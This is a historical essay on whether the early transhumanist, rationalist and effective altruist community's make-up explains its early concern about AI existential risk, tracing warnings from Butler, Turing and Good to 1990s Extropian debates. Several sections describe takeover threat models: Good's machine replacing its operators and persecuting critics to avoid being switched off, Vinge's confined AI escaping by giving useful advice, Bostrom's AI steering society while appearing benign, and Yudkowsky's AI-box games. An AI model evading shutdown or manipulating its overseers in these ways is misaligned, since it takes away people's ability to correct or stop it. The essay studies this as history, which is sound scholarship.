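# Did an Unusual Community Make It Possible to Notice AI Existential Risk?

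## The claim and what would test it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. People worry about this because machines far more capable than humans seem possible in principle, and nothing guarantees that the goals of such machines would match ours. If these machines could also design better ones, progress might become very fast, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

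For years most AI researchers paid little attention to this worry, while a small circle, few of them established in the field, kept discussing it. The circle drew on three overlapping movements. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology, and many were libertarians. The rationalists gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to learn to reason better and to talk about AI. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. "The early community" means the people in these movements who worked on AI risk before about 2015.

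The Extropians' mailing list began in 1991. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the rationalists' best-known writer, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction* dates effective altruism from 2007, when the charity evaluator GiveWell opened, and its name from 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Salon, 2024). That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

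Some people conclude from this history that the early community noticed AI existential risk before mainstream institutions did because its members were contrarian, quantitative, socially odd and much alike. This is the composition claim. Few would deny that the members were unusual or that they noticed the risk early, but it is harder to establish that the community's unusual make-up was the cause.

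### A reporter's second thoughts

*The AI people have been right a lot*, by the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026), is the latest piece to prompt the claim. In the summer of 2015, Matthews went to an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, expecting to hear about mosquito nets and cage-free eggs. Instead, the main panel, which included Bostrom and Elon Musk, discussed AI takeover, and most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He left afraid that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing a useful movement away from helping poor people and animals. His article for Vox, which survives in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), annoyed most of the effective altruists he knew.

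Eleven years later, Matthews calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and he blames two rules of thumb. The first was trust in institutional consensus. He reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock, but none of this was happening. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he supposed, or have little incentive to try. The second was a dislike of anything that resembled futurism. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart a human took too many leaps of imagination. He still distrusts futurist argument in general, and mentions the Extropians' poor record on other predictions, but he grants that it worked "shockingly well" in this case.

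His conclusion is fairly modest. He trusts this particular community much more than he did, and he now listens to its wilder predictions. He says he would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, but now he is only extremely sceptical. He credits the community with being open to the idea that AI could matter enormously. He does not base his argument on its members' sex, schooling or social habits, and he stresses how much they disagreed with one another.

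The essay has two weaknesses as evidence. First, Matthews is not a neutral witness, because he now works for the grant-maker once called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Second, he admits that he does not remember everyone he talked to in 2015. The three he does recall are Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. People tend to remember the cases that turned out well, and because of this selection effect, the three can't show whether a typical attendee was just as far-sighted.

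Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, had admitted much the same mistake ten years earlier. He co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, and his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the dates. He met members of the community in 2007 and could see the basic logic of their worry. But MIRI had no impressive endorsements, and he assumed that the real experts had a strong counterargument they hadn't bothered to write down. In 2012 he guessed that their counterargument was that future AI might work as a tool people consult, rather than as an agent that pursues goals. The next year he moved to San Francisco, got to know people who worked in machine learning, and found no such counterargument. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious. By early 2015 he had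 decided that no academic field treated the question as its own.

That finding suggests a serious alternative to the composition claim. If studying the question was nobody's job, anyone who spent long hours on it would get ahead of others, whatever their temperament. Karnofsky leans toward this explanation. He writes that successful machine-learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to reflect on long-term risks, and that the good mental habits that go with success could not make up for the missing thought. But perhaps only an odd sort of person spends long hours on a question that is nobody's job, in which case the two explanations are hard to separate.

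### Who does argue from make-up

Matthews did make the demographic argument in 2015, but as an accusation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, quotes him in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) on the movement's "very real demographic problem", which produced the "intellectual blinders" behind its "AI obsession". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his complaint that "the computer science majors have convinced each other". This is the composition claim in critical form: a narrow membership convinced itself to care about AI. Someone who later decided that caring about AI was right could use the same account to praise the movement. Matthews doesn't do this in 2026, when he no longer discusses demographics.

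Alexander's reply disputed the premise. Of 813 effective altruists in a recent survey, 77 had given money to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought even this overstated the interest in AI, because only the AI-risk sites had publicised the survey well. He put the world's budget for AI risk at under $5 million a year, against about $50 billion in donations to fight global poverty. He was also willing to bet that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to one friend's weekly dinners, at a table for six. These figures count against Matthews's 2015 argument, but they are also a problem for anyone who wants to reverse it. Donations are a crude measure of concern, but even if a certain background led people to AI risk, fewer than one in ten of these respondents had given money to the main charity working on it.

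A more general version of the claim starts from temperament. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary near-collisions. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concludes that most people are right to ignore clever arguments for strange beliefs, because a false argument can sound as good as a true one. In his view, the few who never learn to ignore them are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but they are also "the only people" who can find out that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. The word "only" makes this a very strong claim. Alexander was not writing about AI in particular, and he does not estimate how many cranks there are for each discovery.

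Yudkowsky's *Lonely Dissent* (2007) is about the courage to say such things aloud. He writes that joining a known rebellion feels like wearing black to school, while being the first to dissent feels like wearing a clown suit. People think you are weird and turn away, rather than getting angry. He says he would have worn the suit, but he counts this as a fault he has to correct for, "just a bias either way". So the community's central writer was warning against its signature trait before there was any success for the trait to explain.

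In *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked for a wider pattern among experts whose alarms went unheeded, including Yudkowsky. Their checklist for judging a warning includes an off-putting personality and "orthogonal" thinking. *Book review* (2018), on the blog Bayesian Investor, applies the checklist to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud and finds that it would have given them fairly low priority, though they were true. The more basic objection from the reviewer, who picks stocks for a living, is that thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and the prescient warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

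Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, draws the opposite lesson from the community's oddness. Greenwood imagines a country that passes over its aviation engineers and pays "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke also contains a causal claim, that the wrong sort of people, if put in charge of a subject, will worry about the wrong thing.

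Other writers point to the habit of expected-value reasoning, which multiplies an outcome's importance by its probability. The journalist Ezra Klein says in *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* that if you give moral weight to everyone who might ever live, then anything that could end humanity tomorrow demands attention today. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post, excerpts Matthews's old article, which describes an extreme form of the argument that he encountered at the conference, with 10⁵² future people at stake. Reducing the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰, a change too small for anyone to detect, would then still save a trillion lives in expectation. Matthews objected that such logic could defend just about anything.

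Karnofsky once thought most of MIRI's supporters argued like this. After more conversations, he reported in the Open Philanthropy document that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford did not. They expected to show that the crucial scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%. If he is right, their case relied less on the exotic arithmetic than critics suppose, because people can take a 10% chance of extinction seriously without counting 10⁵² descendants.

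### Taking "noticing" and "make-up" apart

These writers are often talking about different steps in noticing a risk. There are four: someone has to conceive of the risk, believe that it deserves action, sustain work on it, and persuade others. These steps can be years apart. Other people introduced Karnofsky to the idea in 2007, and he took about eight years to believe that it deserved action. The community was not the first to conceive of the danger, since writers had published warnings about it long before 1991. So if the composition claim is true, it applies to the later steps.

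A trait that helps at one step can hurt at another. Someone who does not mind looking odd may keep working on an unpopular problem for a decade, but may also put off people whose support is needed to solve it. Karnofsky took MIRI's "wacky" reputation among outsiders as a sign that its ideas were wrong. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* addresses the same difficulty at the last step, where a technical community has to win the public's support.

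"Make-up" also covers several things that need separating. A contrarian temperament makes it easy to believe what most people reject. Low concern for looking odd is a separate trait, because plenty of people disagree with the consensus and keep quiet about it. Expected-value reasoning is a method people can learn. Members may also have read the same things, such as the rationalist blogs or Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first. Shared reading is hardly a fact about personality. If it explains why the community noticed AI risk, anybody who read the same things might have come to the same view.

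That leaves demographic likeness, meaning similar age, sex, race, schooling and jobs. Machine-learning departments were also full of young men with computer science degrees, and most of them set the worry aside. Something else must have separated the two groups, even if demographics also played a part.

People who call the community "homogeneous" often conflate internal uniformity, which is how alike a group's members are, with difference from the mainstream, which is how unlike the rest of society or a profession the group is as a whole. A firm of accountants may be very uniform but ordinary, while the people at a science fiction convention may resemble neither the public nor each other. The early community was plausibly both uniform and different, but these properties should have different effects. Starting from unusual premises may help a group see something that others miss. Uniformity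 adds no premises, though it may help members trust one another and keep going when outsiders laugh, and it makes a mistake they all share harder to catch. The AI case therefore may not show that uniform groups notice more, because the community's difference from the mainstream may explain what it noticed.

### How strong a claim?

The strongest version of the composition claim is that the community's unusual make-up was necessary, and that without such people nobody would have completed all four steps in time to matter. To support this, every early and sustained effort on AI risk would have to trace back to the community, and other neglected hazards should show a similar dependence on misfits. One clear counterexample would refute it. The obvious candidate is Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a machine-learning researcher,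 Russell raised the issue at a conference panel in 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out, and in April 2014 he published a warning with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. But the community had been at work for more than a decade by 2013, so using Russell as a counterexample would require showing that it had not influenced him.

A moderate version of the claim is that the community's make-up caused the concern to arise years earlier than it otherwise would have. Dated records would help test this, as would testimony from outsiders about who persuaded them. Karnofsky provides some evidence, since as of 2016 he thought that what attention the problem had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in effective altruism. But he was crediting the community, which doesn't show that its make-up was the reason. To test that, you would want to compare people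 of different temperaments who met the same arguments and see who took them up.

Alternatively, the community's unusual make-up may have accompanied the concern without helping to produce it. On this reading, the concern arose because the community had time, a question nobody else had taken up, and a few good essays. Evidence for this would include people with none of the listed traits taking up the problem just as readily once they had studied it, or equally unusual groups having repeatedly raised false alarms. Those groups are hard to count because people rarely write about warnings they were right to ignore.

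### Would concern have come anyway?

Sceptics of the claim can point to films. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, so nearly everyone had met the idea of machines turning on their makers before the first capable chatbot. On this view, people were already prepared to worry, and AI that worked would have prompted them to do so with or without the rationalists. *Diary of a Doomer* lends this view some unexpected support. Its author had argued about AI risk for years, yet credits language models, more than any change of culture, with showing the AI field that the problems were real.

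The films, however, only explain how people could conceive of the risk. Millions of people watched *The Terminator* without coming to believe the risk was real. The film may even have made belief harder. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, the early effective altruist henryaj remembers the comparisons to *Terminator* and the eye-rolling that went with them. Timing also matters, because concern that begins only once AI works leaves little time to prepare. If the concern would have come anyway, the community's make-up was not necessary, but it could still have brought the concern forward by years.

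The argument also assumes that AI would have started to work well just as soon without the community, which is doubtful. henryaj points out that two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and that others in the movement worked out early how predictably language models improve with size. Salon reports that Jaan Tallinn, one of the first to sign the 2023 pause letter, had been an early investor in DeepMind. henryaj concedes that all of this might have happened anyway. But if the community sped up both the technology and the worry about it, both would have come later without the community, and it is unclear whether people would have had more warning or less.

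The community expected AI to improve quickly and to matter enormously, and Matthews has good reason to concede that it was right about this. Whether it was right about the size of the danger is a separate question. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on the movement's funders, observes that some of the movement's concerns may only be borne out in the future, so they cannot be studied yet. Alexander spent part of the autumn of 2026 arguing with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks AI may not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing about AI dishonorable. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom. Matthews says that his error in 2015 was never a failure to adopt the community's exact assessment of the danger. A readiness to follow alarming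 arguments could have made the early community quick to see that AI might be dangerous, and could also have led it to overestimate the danger.

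## Published warnings before the community existed, 1863 to 1993

The first published warnings about machines taking over came more than a century before the Extropians' mailing list. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser collected such warnings in a timeline from 1863 to 1993. He was then head of the Singularity Institute and posted the timeline on LessWrong as lukeprog.

Muehlhauser's list is the most convenient guide to the early arguments, but he chose the entries with hindsight. He was looking for earlier versions of ideas he already held, and he labelled them in his own community's vocabulary. One entry is a 1947 story about machines that obey an order to guard people from harm, and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser files it under "perverse instantiation", a phrase from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had not yet come out. Such a list was unlikely to include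 people whose worries about machines did not develop into later ideas, and it excludes people who considered the danger and dismissed it.

Muehlhauser does not seem to have been trying to glorify his own side, though. When a commenter asked whether the post had been worth his time, he answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he found none.

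### From a sheep farm to the BBC

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines were evolving, with humans as their breeders. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans, until humans became "the inferior race". He called for every machine to be destroyed. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* suggests this may be the first published argument for halting technology to keep machines from dominating humanity.

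It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant his call for a war on machines. He reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which *Mocking AI Panic* classes as satire. Still, Alan Turing read the novel.

Turing had worked out the basic principles of computation in the 1930s, and by 1951 he was working with the computer at Manchester University. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, one of two talks he gave for the BBC that year, he said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, but said the new danger was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He thought that humans would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient,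 for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester. In a passage quoted in The Creativity Post's *Intelligent Machinery Revisited*, he said that machines that had learned to think would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He proposed no safeguard, and the talk was published only after his death.

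The response was slight. The first talk aired on the Third Programme, a highbrow service whose typical audience Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts at around 90,000. Jones found only one review. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea of a thinking machine but said it did not frighten him, because he thought it rested on a misuse of words.

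Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 essay quoted in *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024), he argued that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He warned that "the dominance of the machine" comes nearer as machines grow more efficient and work at a higher psychological level. Wang takes him to mean that capable machines might question human control and try to reverse it. Wang also traces today's talk of existential risk to cybernetics and transhumanism, but names nobody who read the essay and then acted on it.

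### Good's long campaign

I. J. Good, who had been Turing's chief statistician during the war, stayed with the subject longer than any other writer. In December 1958, while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, he gave a lecture at IBM, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it is about artificial neurons, but on the last page Good sets out an early version of his intelligence explosion, starting from a machine that might cost $100 million. He expects it to lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and says the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

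On the same page, Good described what looks like an early safety strategy. He expected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to the critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Three years later he was more cheerful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves.

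Good's best-known paper is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). People usually quote its claim that such a machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, but they often drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Yet he opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

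Good valued the machine by borrowing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world. He put the machine's value at a million Keyneses, or a "megakeynes", although he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes on it. If the sign is positive, spending that much would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. This expected-value reasoning is as extreme as anything Matthews heard at Google's campus fifty years later, but Good used it to argue for building the machine, so people who reason this way can end up on either side.

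### The 1970 paper

Good's fullest warning, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few computer scientists probably read. He predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and discussed both its promise and its dangers.

Good wrote that some people had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power supply. In the passages that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good explains why this might fail. The machine could first recommend who its operators should be, advising that they be paid well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, so that nobody was left to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

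The scenario involves no violence until the last step. At first the machine only gives advice, which people have good reason to follow because they built the machine to give good advice. By the time anyone wants to cut the power, whoever is beside the switch is either loyal to the machine or not human. Turing had mentioned in passing that the switch might keep machines subservient, but Good treated it as something a clever machine could plan around.

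If the switch can't be relied on, the machine's aims matter a great deal. Good concluded that we must watch the "motivation" of machines, if possible, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison fits his story, because a politician who controls appointments and can discredit critics is also hard to remove. Good did not think a machine needed feelings to have a motivation. In the 1962 essay he had pointed out that a homing missile already behaves as if it were motivated. He did not say how anyone would inspect or set a machine's aims.

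Good thought some outcomes were worse than extinction. If machines without consciousness replaced us, he wrote, their society might carry on in a complex way with nobody to be interested in it. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero, which he considered better than many human societies, in which a few people had lived in luxury while most lived in misery.

Good still thought that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon made it urgent to think about the consequences, because they would be enormous, "good or bad". He hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed that somebody start an association to consider them. He gave this as his main reason for raising the subject.

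Nobody seems to have started the association Good called for. The paper caused a brief stir because Good had let slip details of his secret wartime work, but its argument about machines apparently went uncited for some forty years. The nearest thing to his association is the Singularity Institute, which opened twenty years after his deadline. Its founders knew of his work on the intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with a sentence about Good that refers to that idea and his 1965 paper. There is no sign that the founders knew of his call for an association.

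A 1972 survey makes it less likely that computer scientists ignored Good because they thought such machines were too far off to matter. The survey, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in a study of past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It found that 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% in 20 to 50 years. So two years after Good's appeal, more than half of the people best placed to answer it expected the technology within 50 years, but they still formed no association. After about 1973, Muehlhauser found, few experts discussed such machines as even a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's early optimism had failed so badly.

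In 1982 Good suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to settle the philosophical problems of ethics, since people had failed to do so in 2,500 years. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a short biography. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his 1965 opening line should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got his copy years later from Good's former assistant.

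### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He expected the threat to come from competition, which did not require an intelligence explosion, because machines merely as clever as people would already have enormous advantages over them. But he thought that a culture that stood still would die anyway, from a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun, and that only one that grew fast enough had a chance of surviving forever. He therefore argued for going faster, which was nearly the opposite of the lesson the early community would draw from the risk.

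Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and quoted Good as having seen some of its implications. He also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over the years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This is close to Good's point about the operators, since in both cases the machine escapes by being useful.

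Vinge's essay came out two years after the Extropians' list began, so it overlaps with the early community. Of these writers, he had the most visible effect on what came later, since the Singularity Institute took its name from the event he described.

Novelists had written about much of the rest by then. In *Colossus* (1966), an arms race between two superpowers produces a computer that takes over the planet. In *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads from one computer to another, learns to protect itself, and fakes its own death so that it can grow more powerful unnoticed. Many of the arguments that the early community made famous were in print before it formed.

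### How far each writer got

All six writers conceived of the risk, but they differed in their relationship to the profession and in how far they got through the other steps of noticing.

| Writer | Position | Believed it deserved action | Sustained work on it | Persuaded others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Outsider: sheep farmer, then novelist | Yes, though perhaps in jest | Returned to it in 1872 | Turing borrowed the image |
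| Turing | Insider: founder of computing | Proposed nothing | Two talks in 1951 | Only one known review, unconvinced |
| Wiener | Insider in a neighbouring field | Warned in public | Unclear | No organised effort known |
| Good | Insider: statistician and early computer user | Yes: aims, safeguards, an association | On and off for 40 years | No association; readers decades later |
| Moravec | Insider: roboticist | No, he urged speed | Unclear | No organised effort known |
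| Vinge | Partly an insider: academic and novelist | Thought confinement would fail | Novel and essay, 1992–93 | Later groups took up his "singularity" |

Butler is the only complete outsider here, so being an outsider was clearly not necessary for having the idea. Sustained work on the idea was much rarer. Good came closest, but the subject was a sideline to his career in statistics, and he had no colleagues to carry it on.

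### A type of person or a type of community

A defender of the composition claim can answer that these men were early rationalists in all but name, and it is easy to imagine Good or Turing on LessWrong. Good belonged to the Bayesian minority among statisticians, who start from a personal degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. In the 1965 paper he describes rationality in terms of maximising expected utility. He was also eccentric. According to Barrat, he liked to point out that he had arrived in Virginia at the seventh hour of the seventh day of the seventh month, and he went through ten secretaries in thirteen years. The assistant who finally stayed called him "a bizarre little man", with evident affection. Turing played a version of chess in which each player had to run around the garden after every move.

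This is suggestive but weak evidence about temperament. Barrat was writing a portrait, and writers of portraits tend to include quirks. Butler was not a mathematician, and many eccentric mathematicians must have worked in wartime codebreaking without ever warning anyone about machines.

Jones describes four other computing pioneers who spoke in the same BBC series as Turing, which allows a rough comparison. They repeatedly reassured listeners that their work was not leading to "electronic brains". Douglas Hartree said that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, who had taught Turing and worked with him as a codebreaker, was less certain but did not pursue the question. Turing, unlike Hartree, thought that a suitably programmed computer could be a brain. Someone who believes this can easily go on to ask what happens when the machine is cleverer than we are,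 but someone who thinks that computers only follow orders has no reason to ask. An unconventional temperament may have helped Turing reach his opinion of computers, but the opinion alone is enough to explain why he saw a danger that the others did not mention.

Even if the link with temperament is real, it concerns a type of person, whereas the composition claim is about a type of community. One unusual person with a naval salary can publish an idea, but keeping it going for decades usually takes other people to argue with it, pay for work on it and pick it up when its author turns to something else. Good seems to have understood this, since he asked for an association, though he didn't suggest that its members should be contrarian or much alike.

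But several of these writers knew each other or each other's work. Turing and Good talked about intelligent machines during the war, and both then joined Newman's computing project at Manchester. In his IBM lecture, Good mentions a conversation with Wiener. In 1974 the writer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated the first sentence of Good's 1965 paper almost word for word, then added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant. So the six people in the table probably made fewer than six independent discoveries, which makes the timeline a poor guide to how often people reach the idea on their own.

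The British computing circle of the 1940s could be called a small community of like-minded mathematicians, but it formed to break codes and build computers, and nothing suggests that its members ever considered the danger as a group. By contrast, when Muehlhauser sorted a large collection of AI forecasts by who had made them, one of the main sources was "a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s".

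## Mailing lists and organisational records, 1991 to 2015

Much of that group met on the Extropians' mailing list. Max More, one of the two graduate students who set up the Extropy Institute, recalls in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that the list started without funding. Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) names among the list's prominent members Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the three most likely inventors of Bitcoin.

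Tabarrok read through the old messages and was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. But he knew what he was looking for, and the members also discussed many other subjects. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains some 256,000 messages. One folder in the *Extropians* archive holds 1,633, with subject lines that include Ebola, cryonics and the Darwin Awards. Wei Dai, who put a copy of the archive online, noted under *AI Risk & Opportunity* that it covers 1996 to 2003, so it lacks the list's first five years.

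Members quoted one another line by line, often replied the same day, and put numbers on their beliefs. They also took big ideas seriously enough to criticise them. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with Vinge himself for two weeks that September. Only eight people wrote the 15 posts in a selection from that debate, so the list may have had a fairly small core despite its large archive.

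### An argument in September 1996

By the summer of 1996 members were arguing about what would stop a malicious AI from harming people. In a thread called *Thinking about the future*, Hanson (1996), then at Caltech and later a well-known economist, trusted deterrence. He wrote that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and that if this threat was not enough, people might also kill all its kin.

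Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, replied on 3 September that this would not help against the kind of machine transhumanists had in mind. He wrote that people could switch off a moderately clever AI that misbehaved in a laboratory, but a mind a million times faster than a human brain might steer a whole society through subtle, reasonable-seeming suggestions while appearing perfectly decent.

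Bostrom thought that its ability to do this depended on how much psychology and sociology was left to discover. If societies follow regularities that look like coincidence to us, a machine that understood them could exploit them. It would also need less influence if the world was already close to some disaster, such as a laboratory virus or a quarrel between China and the United States. He concluded that if there were only one such machine and it was malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

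Three people replied within hours. Hanson agreed that a single mean AI far ahead of everyone else would have us at its mercy, but he thought no AI was likely to be far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted the argument about manipulation, since mere books had already caused so much turmoil, but he doubted that a superintelligence would be motivated to destroy civilisation. It would have many projects, human cooperation would help with most of them, and a wish to destroy civilisation would lose out to the rest, much as bloodlust in people usually loses out to the desire for sex and money. He suspected he was "being an ostrich" and asked for counterarguments.

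Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, thought Bostrom had understated the problem. Clemmensen argued that an AI that could add to its own intelligence would need weeks, not decades, and that it could be dangerous without being malicious. Unless preserving humanity was one of its active goals, it was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect". In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point about malice under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice".

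The next day Bostrom replied to Hanson's objection. He argued that if an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would help it find the next, and the contest might be over before anyone else knew it had begun. Even if progress was slower and there were many AIs, they would in effect descend from the first one and might inherit its values. He listed three ways the first could turn out bad: by accident, because a bad group built it, or because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to see that annihilating humans is for the best. He added in brackets that perhaps we should let it happen in that last case.

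Good and Vinge had both already published versions of the idea that a machine could get its way by being helpful, but Good had nobody to argue with about it. Bostrom's claim drew three objections in an afternoon, and he had to improve it overnight. Clemmensen also asked how "the extended transhumanist community" could get a superintelligence to value humanity, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

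All four men took it for granted that machines might become vastly more intelligent than people, at a time when few AI experts discussed even human-level machines. They disagreed about whether the danger was serious, and some of them never came to think it was. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether one AI could race ahead of the rest, in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

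Yudkowsky also turned the question about manipulation into a game. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who had to decide whether to let it out. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he talked his way out in March and July 2002 and in August 2005. Three volunteers from a friendly circle are very little evidence about society at large, but the games suggest that people can overestimate how well they would resist persuasion, even by a human.

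### Wanting it sooner

The same messages make it harder to credit the community with foresight, because they show that many members wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky was among the most impatient.

In March 1999, when he was 19, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He most feared nanotechnology, either as a weapon or as "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as concluding that we were "dead meat" without some kind of transhuman intelligence "real soon".

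den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round. Nanotechnology and ordinary war were fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superhuman mind would be completely unpredictable, and everyone would be at its mercy. A rational person would therefore delay it at almost any cost. This sounds like the modern case for caution, except that den Otter wanted the delay to last only until he could become superhuman himself, and he proposed to wait on Mars.

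Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that a superintelligence might be benevolent, while goo would certainly not decide to spare anyone. *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Brown, 1999) quotes him as calling how such minds would treat us "a fifty-fifty coinflip". But he thought this chance was ten times larger than the chance of all other happy outcomes combined, so he argued that people should create a superintelligence "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

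Yudkowsky appears to have noticed the risk. He put the chance of a bad outcome at one in two and weighed it against the alternatives, as an expected-value reasoner should. His calculation, like Good's, favoured going ahead, in his case because he believed that something worse was coming first. The beliefs he based it on later changed.

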